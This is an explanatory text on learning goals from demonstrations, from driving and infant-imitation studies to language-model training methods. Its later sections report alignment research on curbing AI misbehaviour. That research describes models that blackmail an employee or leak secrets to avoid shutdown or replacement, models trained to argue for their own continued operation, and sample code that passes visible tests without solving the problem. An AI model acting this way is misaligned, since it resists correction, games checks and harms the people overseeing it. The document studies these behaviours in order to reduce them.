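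Watching people in varied environments, which worked for the doors, doesn't help with this problem. An observer can use it to tell goals apart only after assuming something about how people choose their actions. When the builder swaps the doors, someone who loves the garden and has good judgement goes right, but so does someone who hates the garden and always picks the option they like least.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision can help identify their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is good. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if the chance is poor. Anyone who could read Alice's program and knew what its variables stood for would know which goal she had. Recordings of where a person looks are cruder evidence of the same kind, and might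 show whether Alice was studying the cards or Bob's face.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the learner does with the goal. A program that only predicts or copies the crane operator can use any explanation that fits, because they all predict the same movements. But if the program tries to do better than the operator, or acts where the operator never would, the explanation it has adopted determines whether it finishes the job faster, takes more care or smashes the load.

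Asking operators what they wanted also requires an assumption, because speech is behaviour too. If an operator's planner always worked against their wishes, an operator who wanted to go slowly could say "I was trying to go faster." A listener who assumes that people usually mean what they say can conclude that the operator wanted to go faster, which 200 recorded attempts left open.

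## When what people do is not what they want

A crane operator who says "I was trying to go faster" is reporting a gap between what they did and what they wanted. An observer can't measure that gap from behaviour alone, but one who knows its usual causes can look for them.

If a driver brakes too early by mistake and stops well short of a junction, a car that copies this will be copying something the driver regrets. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had to deal with such mistakes in a driving simulator in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*. One person who tried the simulator recognised a replay of their own driving because it stopped early at an intersection, where they had misjudged the stiff brake.

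The same driver may follow the car in front too closely every day without ever deciding to. The clean-up effect that smoothed the pilots' flying wouldn't remove a habit like this. The driver may not be able to point the habit out, either. When Basu and colleagues disguised people's driving and played it back to them, about half failed to recognise it as their own.

The driver may also go slowly at night because they see badly in the dark. A car with radar wouldn't have this problem, so it would gain nothing by copying the slow speed. People sometimes allow for constraints like this when they copy one another, and experiments with infants have tested how early they start doing so.

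On another day the driver turns off the main road because the radio has reported an accident. The recording shows the turn but not the radio report, so a program might infer that the driver likes the side road. Researchers at DeepMind have shown that a program can go wrong in such cases no matter how many recordings it has.

### Drivers who did not want their own driving

Developers can make a car suit its owner by having it learn from the owner's driving. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu points out that training on demonstrations assumes they represent the best driving. Basu and colleagues tested whether people want a car that drives the way they do.

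In the first session, 15 students, most of them aged 18 to 24, each drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers asked them to drive as they would on real roads. In a later session, the students were passengers and experienced four driving styles on each of four stretches of road. They rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own.

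One driving style was aggressive. A second was defensive, which meant, for example, leaving more room and turning more slowly. A third was the student's own driving from the first session, and the last was another student's. The researchers didn't tell students that their own driving was included. They changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out wobbles in the steering.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one stretch, and overall they preferred significantly more defensive driving than their own. Yet on each stretch, between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs. Between 46 and 67 per cent failed to pick out their own driving, which is only somewhat better than the 75 per cent expected from random guessing among four styles.

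The correlations show the same thing. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Students who thought they drove more defensively also tended to prefer a more defensive style, with a correlation of 0.86. But how defensively they thought they drove had a correlation of only 0.40 with how they had actually driven.

An owner who told such a car to "drive like me" would therefore mislead it with the instruction as well as the demonstration, because they would mean "drive the way I think I drive".

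There are at least two explanations for the gap. People may want different things as passengers than as drivers, and Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. In that case the recordings may show only what the students wanted while driving. Or the students may have driven more aggressively than they would have liked as drivers or passengers, from habit or because they misjudged distances. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Students may also have called a style their own because they liked it.

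The students also didn't always want a car to drive more cautiously than they did. When a slow car ahead forced a lane change, several students had left more room than even the defensive car did, and the average student preferred less room than they had left. One complained that a replay of their own driving left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably". So a developer couldn't fix the problem by making every car a little more cautious than its owner.

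The evidence is limited. The simulator didn't move, which makes speed harder to judge, and students could choose from only four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted. The main statistical test treated about 60 pairs of scores from 15 people as independent. Students also gave their preferences as ratings, which can depend on how the question is asked. Still, these students demonstrated one style and chose another, and nothing in the first session would have revealed the difference.

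### Doing a task and showing it

The students in the simulator were just driving. If they had been teaching someone, they might have deliberately driven differently, because a good teacher picks examples that rule out other explanations. Suppose a teacher can give three examples to convey the idea of even numbers. The sets 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 both qualify, but a learner who saw the first would probably think the rule was "the number 2".

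Ho and colleagues applied this idea to actions. In their model, someone doing a task mostly takes the best available path. Someone showing the task to others imagines an observer trying to infer the goal, and favours the paths that would make that observer most confident of the right goal. They tested the model in two online experiments, each with about 60 people.

In the first experiment, people moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. If the correct goal was up and to the right, a person could go right first or up first, and both routes were equally short. But another goal lay directly to the right, so an observer would take longer to work out the correct goal if the person went right first.

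Two goals allowed such a choice, and each came up three times. People who were showing took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. Those who were showing didn't strictly need to take it, because the observer would see which goal they reached in the end.

In the second experiment, people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and only the demonstrator knew which. People doing the task headed for the finish, while people showing it wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones that everyone knew were safe, and walked in loops. People showing the task revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people doing it.

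These detours carried no penalty because they crossed safe tiles, and both groups earned about the same number of points. The detours also helped a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which recovered the true values of the colours more accurately from showing than from doing. People might loop less if each extra step took time or money.

Nobody in the experiment wanted the learner to walk in loops. A program that copied actions would have learned to loop, whereas one that inferred goals learned which tiles were safe. So a demonstration can convey a goal well and still be a poor one to copy. Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain in a later paper that this kind of demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the demonstrator means to convey something. Without that understanding, the observer can't see why a teacher paused, repeated a step or exaggerated it. If the potter slowly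 shakes a box three times while looking at the helper, the helper should learn that shaking matters, but not that every box needs three shakes.

### Misjudging whether someone is teaching

A learner can mistake someone who is just going about their business for someone who is teaching, or the reverse. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which error is worse. In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes it half the time, while a person who is teaching always takes it, to show that it's allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

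Now the robot, which started out considering both possibilities equally likely, sees the person on the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, the probability that the grass is allowed falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

To see what each error costs, suppose crossing the grass earns the robot three points if it's allowed, loses one if it's forbidden, and the pavement earns nothing. At a probability of one third, crossing still gains a third of a point on average, so the robot crosses. At zero, it doesn't. These are its average scores:

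| Robot's assumption | Person is just walking | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Just walking | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Teaching | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The robot does best if it correctly assumes teaching, and worst if it assumes teaching when there is none. Other stakes would change the scores, but Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking a doer for a teacher never costs less than the reverse, provided the robot and the person want the same result. The proof compares both errors with the case where the person is just doing the task and the robot knows it:

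1. If the person starts teaching and the robot doesn't notice, the result is at least as good, because the person chose their actions to help exactly that robot.
2. If the person doesn't teach but the robot assumes they do, the result is at best equal, because the robot has stopped using the best interpretation of what it sees.

The first step assumes that people who try to teach don't make things worse. Milli and Dragan tested the result on real people's demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. As expected, assuming people were teaching when they were just doing the task led to worse guesses about the tiles than assuming they were just doing the task when they were teaching. But even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed no teaching did slightly better than the one that assumed teaching, though that difference could be due to chance.

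Part of the reason is that only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach behaved more like the model of a teacher than the model of a doer. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90 per cent accuracy, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. The mixture explains only some of the shortfall, so the teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

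Giving the robot a more accurate model of teachers didn't help. A model can predict people's actions better overall and still be worse for inferring their goals. The more accurate model may have been better at predicting actions that only one goal would produce, where the robot could already infer the goal, but worse at predicting ambiguous ones.

On this evidence, a learner that isn't sure whether someone is teaching should assume they aren't. It will miss some of what a good teacher meant to convey, but it won't read a warning into everything an ordinary person doesn't do. The test covered only one small game with eight possible goals, but the proof is more general.

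### Infants and unfinished actions

People can often tell what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether children can do this before they can talk about it. Forty 18-month-olds watched an adult with five unfamiliar toys, including a dumbbell that came apart if pulled hard. Some children saw the adult pull it apart. Others saw the adult try three times and fail, with a hand slipping off one end or the other. The adult gave no sign of disappointment. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

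With ten children in each group and five toys, each group had 50 chances to complete an action:

| What the children saw | Actions completed |
|---|---|
| The completed action | 38 |
| Failed attempts only | 40 |
| The adult handling the toy in some other way | 10 |
| No demonstration | 12 |

Children who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen success, and they didn't copy the slips. In a second experiment, 60 other children watched either a person or a mechanical device with pincers fail to pull the dumbbell apart. Of those who watched the person, 60 per cent then pulled it apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age interpret people's movements, but not a machine's, in terms of goals.

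The children may instead have learned what the toys could do. If an adult keeps dropping a loop beside a hook, a child may notice that loops fit on hooks without considering what the adult wanted. In *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, Huang, Heyes and Charman added conditions that drew attention to what the toys could do or placed their parts close together. Over the full 20 seconds, infants in these conditions completed as many actions as those who saw failed or successful attempts. Huang and Charman (2005) found that videos of the objects moving worked about as well as videos of failed attempts.

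Meltzoff's mechanical device is some evidence against this explanation, since the dumbbell moved in much the same way in both cases. But that experiment used only the dumbbell, and the explanation is most plausible for the other four toys, which each involved bringing two things together. So 18-month-olds can reliably produce the intended result after seeing a failed action, but they may not always do it by thinking about intentions.

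Children also copy movements that have no purpose. Among those who saw the adult handle the toys in some other way, nine out of ten copied at least one of these movements, such as sliding a stick across the top of a box. When children see no goal, they may treat the movement itself as the goal.

A better-known experiment tested whether infants allow for constraints. Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, had an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with her hands. In the version published in 2002, 69 per cent of the infants used their own heads when her hands had been free, compared with 21 per cent when she had been holding the blanket. The researchers argued that an adult with free hands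 must have had some reason to use her head, whereas the blanket explained the odd action and gave infants no reason to copy it.

In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suspected that the blanket simply distracted the infants. They repeated the original experiment and got a similar result. Then they had the adult wear the blanket throughout five minutes of play beforehand, kicking a ball instead of using her hands. These infants had more opportunity to see that her hands were busy, but they copied the head action about as often as infants who had seen free hands.

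Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no effect of the blanket at all in 63 children:

| Study | Copied when hands were free | Copied when hands were occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original method | 71% | 29% |
| Beisert and colleagues, familiar blanket | – | 73% |
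| Heimann and colleagues | 46% | 46% |

The adults in the 2017 study didn't pretend to be cold, so the children may not have understood why the adults' hands were covered. Heimann and colleagues mention another replication in which the adult shivered and said she was cold, and the original difference reappeared (65 and 24 per cent). The difference was much smaller when the adult didn't look at or speak to the infant, which suggests that infants also respond to signs that someone is teaching them.

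Other researchers proposed that infants copy the action when the adult's posture matches their own, because infants need their hands on the table to lean forward. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argued that the results used to support this account have other explanations. The account also can't explain why infants copied the adult once they were used to the blanket.

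The familiar-blanket result damages the original interpretation most, although it comes from only 15 infants. Citing the lamp experiment as proof that people discount constraints almost from birth would be rash. Adults certainly can discount a constraint if they know about it.

### Copying someone who knows more

A copier can also go wrong because it lacks information the expert had. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either. Someone tells an expert where it is, and the expert always opens the right box. A program learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

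The program can predict the expert well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of one half. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prize is there:

(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

This is correct, because the expert would never have opened box 1 if the prize had been in box 2.

Now the program has to choose a box without being told where the prize is. It imitates the expert by opening each box half the time. If it applies the same calculation to its own choice, it will conclude that the prize is certain to be in whichever box it picks, even though it will find the frog half the time.

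The expert's choice was evidence because it depended on where the prize was. The program's choice doesn't, so it has the same probability of one half wherever the prize is, and the correct calculation is:

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

Ortega and colleagues call the error a *self-delusion*. To avoid it, a program has to treat its own actions as interventions, which can affect what happens next but are not evidence about what was already true. It can still learn from the results of its actions.

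With only one choice to make, the delusion does little harm, but it can build up. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five options, one of which paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knew the best option and chose it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a copier happens to try option 3 and it pays nothing. These are the probabilities it would then assign to option 3 being the best:

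| Stage | Treats its choice as evidence | Treats its choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing option 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After option 3 pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

After trying option 3 and seeing it fail, the deluded copier is more confident in it than before. In one simulated run, such a copier chose the same wrong option in 19 of 20 rounds, although that option succeeded only five times. Two of the three deluded copiers settled mainly on a wrong option. All three copiers that treated their choices as interventions explored more at first and mostly chose the best option by the end.

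The same error could affect a language model. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that has learned from people who knew the menu. It guesses that cheeseburgers are available, then treats its own sentence as if it came from someone who had seen the menu. A customer corrects it, but it soon repeats the claim.

More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem. Suppose the program practises on a recording in which the expert opened box 1, but the program opens box 2. The recording doesn't show what was in box 2. The program could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, but in every one of those the prize was in box 2. It would learn that whichever box it opens contains the prize. This problem differs from that of the car that braked whenever the brake light came on, which had information it should have ignored.

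An expert can help during training by saying what they would have done at each point in the program's own attempts. The program then learns to predict the expert's choices without mistaking its own for the expert's. This also works when the expert knows something the program will never be told, but recordings can't replace an expert who is available during training.

The problem is small if the program can infer the hidden fact from its observations. If the boxes were glass, nobody would need to tell it where the prize was. A commuter's car might detect a queue of traffic ahead and infer why the driver had turned off. If it couldn't, someone would have to tell it about the radio report, or at least that such reports exist. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions", and a recording of the actions may not contain those reasons.

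## Demonstrations, reasons and principles in training language models

Language models are trained on text examples, which can include reasons that a recording leaves out. A sample answer can explain why it is right, while a recording of a commuter turning off the main road doesn't show the radio report that prompted the turn. Language models also start with concepts that earlier learners lacked. The cup-carrying robot could never learn to keep the cup upright because tilting wasn't on its list, but a model that has read millions of pages already connects cups with spills.

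Despite these advantages, the same sample answers can still fit several possible goals. Experiments since 2024 suggest that the goal a language model learns depends heavily on the words that accompany the examples. In many of these experiments, other models wrote the examples, often by following written principles. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a model learns from examples than of what people convey through them.

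### The same refusals, with and without reasons

Anthropic, which develops Claude, tests its models with fictional workplace stories that offer a tempting way to misbehave. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can accept the shutdown or blackmail the employee. In other stories, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across these three tests.

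In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts. They generated stories much like the tests and kept transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent, although every transcript showed the right decision in a situation close to those tested. Selecting transcripts by their scores from the reward model used in Claude's ordinary training worked even less well. The researchers think this reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging how to behave in such stories.

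They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act openly and within established rules. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model being trained saw only the responses. In these responses the model again resisted the temptation, but it discussed its values and obligations more often. Training on the new responses cut misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

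| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Refusals | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without its final rewrite | 19% |

Both sets of refusals were demonstrations. The model gave its reasons in the visible part of its answers, with its private reasoning switched off, so the experiment compared demonstrations with and without explanations rather than demonstrations with instructions.

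The reasons may also not account for the whole improvement, because some of the explained examples may have shown better actions as well as better reasons. The most effective instruction told the model to object openly to unjust rules and leave the final decision to people. In one of the resulting transcripts, the model plans to document an unfair test and raise it through the proper channels.

The advice examples are stronger evidence that a model can learn something general from explanations. In these examples, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model only gives advice, explaining what it would be right to do. Training on about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of stories resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its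 behaviour.

The quality of the advice mattered greatly. Claude's constitution is a long document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. Much of what these demonstrations conveyed therefore came from a written document.

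Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of relying on examples that resemble the test. Anthropic trained it on stories similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those stories, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. It does show that a test can stop being informative once a model has trained on similar examples.

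### Principles before examples

Another way to give a model the reasons is to teach them before it sees any examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, start from the hypothesis that demonstrations underspecify how a model should behave in new situations, especially when the intended lesson is a complex principle. Companies often write down the behaviour they want in a document called a *model specification*, or model spec. The researchers use it in three steps:

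1. A model first learns to predict ordinary text in the usual way.
2. It then trains on many artificial documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it.
3. Finally, it trains on example conversations that follow the specification.

To test the idea, Li and colleagues wrote conversations in which an assistant states its taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone with these tastes might value things that are cheap and easy to find, value things associated with America, or just like those cheeses. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents that explained the tastes by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by American culture. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

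The first model's answers then favored affordable art, clothes and transport. The second model's answers were more pro-American on political and cultural questions. Neither subject had come up in the cheese conversations.

In Bayesian terms, the documents changed the prior probabilities. If they make affordability nine times as likely as patriotism, and both fit the cheese examples equally well, affordability is still nine times as likely after training on the examples. The examples also mattered, since models that read the documents without training on the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly. Presumably the examples helped to establish that the assistant acts on the principle it has read about.

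Li and colleagues also tried the method on stories in which an email agent finds out that a company may replace it and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The example conversations were short exchanges without any such temptation. These are the average rates of misbehaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
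| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Models trained on the documents needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as much example data to do equally well. However, with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misbehaviour without the documents. So, at least on this test, enough demonstrations with explanations can show which lesson is intended on their own.

The researchers then tested what a specification should contain by writing three versions with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed sub-rules until it was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour. Explanations did more than sub-rules to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with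 explanations and to 12 per cent with sub-rules.

Training a model on descriptions of good behaviour is not always enough to make it behave well. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that make the right choice. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that make the wrong choice, and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics and coding.

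On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. In realistic conversations, the two that had read about AI behaviour did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acts on its own, the three were indistinguishable on average. The copy that had read about bad behaviour sometimes did better than the one that had read about good behaviour.

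This result doesn't contradict the cheese experiment, because OpenAI's documents told stories about AIs in general and did not explain a particular specification. Its model also had no safety training afterwards, so the documents had no demonstrations to clarify. Li and colleagues likewise found that documents alone achieved far less than documents followed by examples.

### Reasons, rules and filler

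In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) asked whether reasons also help with very simple behaviour. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on maths problems with boxed final answers. They wanted it to learn to box every answer, including gift suggestions and technical advice.

Training on examples alone mostly taught the model to box maths answers, and it boxed only 10.3 per cent of non-maths answers. When each example also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, the model boxed 94.5 per cent of them. It did about as well when the researchers excluded the box itself from training and used only the rest of the response.

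That sentence states the general rule, like the spoken instruction about hats in Hart's example, but doesn't explain why anyone would want a box. The result is therefore better evidence that it helps to state how far a rule extends than that it helps to give reasons. It agrees with the human teaching experiments in which words helped most with rules that examples left ambiguous.

In one control test, De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the rule with an irrelevant sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The model still boxed 62.5 per cent of non-maths answers, even though the sentence doesn't mention boxes. With other filler sentences, the rate was 21.5 per cent or higher. The researchers have no explanation for this. Perhaps the model learned to include the familiar sentence in any answer and then carried on as it had in training.

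Whatever the cause, this filler produced about three fifths as much improvement as the stated rule. So when adding reasons to examples improves a model's behaviour, researchers can't attribute all of the gain to what the reasons mean. *Teaching Claude Why* has no comparable test with irrelevant text of the same length.

De la Fuente and Conmy also trained models to care about animal suffering and, separately, to argue for their own continued operation. In both cases, examples with explicit reasons produced the behaviour more strongly than examples that made the same recommendation but gave ordinary practical reasons instead. The weaker examples still contained some reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including reasons either.

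Most developers would not want the second behaviour. In one test, a model trained this way served as a university help-desk assistant during a change of systems. The user kept asking for a short note about an incident, but the model repeatedly recommended that the university keep it running. Explanations can evidently make a bad lesson generalise as effectively as a good one.

Training on explained examples also lowered the model's score on a test of difficult science questions when a different model had written the reasoning. Reasoning that the model had written itself lowered the score less but taught the behaviour less strongly. De la Fuente and Conmy found a similar loss of ability in models that Li and colleagues had released. In their own version of that training, they prevented most of the loss by mixing in the model's own answers to unrelated requests.

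Further training can also undo these improvements. The researchers trained two of the released models on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the model trained only on example conversations lost 88 per cent of its improvement, while the model trained first on the documents lost 39 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of similar documents lasted through a period of trial-and-error training, though this training rewarded harmless behaviour.

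### Rewarding behaviour across many settings

Models can also learn general lessons from rewards for what they do. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a set of difficult conversations in 12 fields, such as law and education. Each targeted one of 15 traits, such as honesty or openness to correction, and came with criteria for judging the model's response. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues devoted 5 per cent of a model's trial-and-error training to these conversations and compared that model with one given the same amount of ordinary training.

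The researchers then gave both models 53 tests that did not come from these conversations, some public and some internal to OpenAI, where the researchers work. The first model did better on 44 and significantly worse on three, with an average lead of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14 to 40 per cent.

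Training on behaviour therefore does not always give narrow results. These conversations covered many more kinds of situation than the refusals that worked poorly for Claude, and the model learned from rewards for its own attempts instead of reproducing finished answers. Either difference could explain the better result. The rewards also depended on written criteria for each situation, so the intent behind them still reached the model partly through words.

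### An instruction attached to an example

If the potter says "I've run out of bubble wrap" while reaching for a newspaper, the helper sees the same packing but learns that the newspaper is a substitute. *Inoculation prompting* applies this idea to language models. A trainer who has to use flawed examples adds an instruction that asks for the flaw, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

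*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on these answers learned both habits. The researchers then trained another copy on the same answers, with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without that instruction, the second copy answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead removed the capitals and left the Spanish.

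The instruction works by making the unwanted habit unsurprising. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as a ratio. In simplified form, what an example teaches is:

log₂ (how often the behaviour appears in the examples / how likely the model already was to produce it)

Suppose a model would answer in Spanish once in a thousand times, and every example is in Spanish. Spanish is then 1,000 times as frequent in the examples as in the model's own answers, and this ratio amounts to about 10 bits of pressure to change. If the instruction raises the model's probability of answering in Spanish to 90 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.11 and the pressure to 0.15 bits. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any more likely, so the model still learns them. The blanket in the lamp experiment was meant to have a similar effect.

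Tan and colleagues found direct support for this account. They taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals. An instruction that relied on this fact protected the model from learning to write in capitals itself, but only after the model had learned the fact. The protection therefore came from what the instruction meant to the model.

The same account may explain why, in earlier research, a model trained to write code with hidden security holes also began to express hostility to people and give harmful advice. This mostly didn't happen when the requests said that the insecure code was for teaching. The stated purpose apparently changed whether the same code suggested a malicious author or a helpful one.

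A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. In one, every sample program passed the visible test without solving the problem. With two of the four instructions tested, a model trained entirely on these programs wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. It apparently learned how to write and present code without learning to cheat. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on a particular programming language, worked much worse.

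Small changes in wording can greatly weaken the effect. To stop a model from learning to agree with users' mistakes, Wichers and colleagues told it during training, "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. In general, the instructions that most strongly produced a flaw before training were the best at preventing the model from learning it.

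An instruction can also make training on good examples more effective. Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to pursue goals ruthlessly before well-behaved responses, and training on the combination reduced misbehaviour further. This fits the ratio above, because good behaviour is more surprising from a model that has just been told to be ruthless.

The method depends on someone suspecting the flaw, though they can describe it loosely. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" protected models against several kinds of bad data. But a trainer who hasn't noticed that every sample answer opens with a compliment has no reason to ask for compliments, so the model will learn to give them. A protected model may also still misbehave when prompted. Tan and colleagues found that telling one "You write insecure code" could bring out the broader misbehaviour.

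### Learning one person's style

Personal writing style is easier to show than to describe. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method for learning a person's style from fewer than ten writing samples. The model first trains briefly on the samples, then writes its own answers to the requests those samples answered. DITTO treats the person's text as better than anything the model wrote, and the model's later attempts as mostly better than its earlier ones. The model trains on these comparisons, writes new answers and repeats the process.

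One email can therefore be used to generate any number of comparisons without anyone making them by hand. This matches the account of a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done. Shaikh and colleagues report that demonstrations used this way were about ten times as efficient as asking a person to choose between pairs of answers.

They tested DITTO with 16 people, many of them doctoral students with experience of instructing language models. Each wrote or edited four sample emails and also developed an instruction for GPT-4, then a leading model. They later compared emails from five methods without knowing which was which:

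| Method | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 with the person's own instruction | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the person's samples in its prompt | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the samples | 55.5% |
| DITTO | 68.8% |

The two middle versions of GPT-4 give the fairest comparison of demonstrations with instructions, because only the person's input differed. The version given samples led by less than five points, a small margin in a study of 16 people. DITTO's larger lead came from training a different, much smaller model on the samples instead of placing them in the prompt. The study is therefore stronger evidence for DITTO as a way of using demonstrations than for demonstrations over instructions.

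Later work on literary style has also favoured training over prompting. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, the correlation between experts' ratings of quality and of faithfulness to an author's style was 0.64 when the model had only been prompted and 0.39 after it was trained on the author's books. The researchers suggest that prompted models imitated style badly enough to lower experts' overall opinion of the writing.

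Training needs much more text than prompting. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) trained GPT-4o on the books of 30 living authors, which took 583 times as many tokens on average. Adding more samples to a prompt doesn't necessarily help. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best results with five. This may be partly because the model didn't use such a long prompt well, and the newest models may do better.

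### Reading a goal off demonstrations

Fine-tuning and DITTO can teach a model to write like someone without producing a description of what that person was aiming at. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, wanted a reward function that people could read and check. Their method, PARED, applies inverse reinforcement learning to whole answers:

1. The designers choose a few measurable features of an answer. The experiments used eight, including its length, the topics it covers, and another model's scores for how helpful and how harmless it is.
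2. The program measures these features in the expert answers and in answers from the model it is training.
3. A simple classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. It gives each answer a probability of having come from the expert, based on the features, their squares and their products.
4. The logarithm of that probability becomes the reward. An answer with a 90 per cent chance of being the expert's scores −0.1, and one with a 10 per cent chance scores −2.3.
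5. The model trains to earn more reward without straying too far from its original behaviour. As its answers change, the program refits the classifier to the new ones.

Despite the title, the expert answers came from another model. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 of them, half for adults and half for children, and the researchers used them to train the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. A third model then judged whether each trained version gave better answers than the original:

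| Training | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the expert answers | 79.0% |
| PARED only | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then comparisons won by expert answers | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

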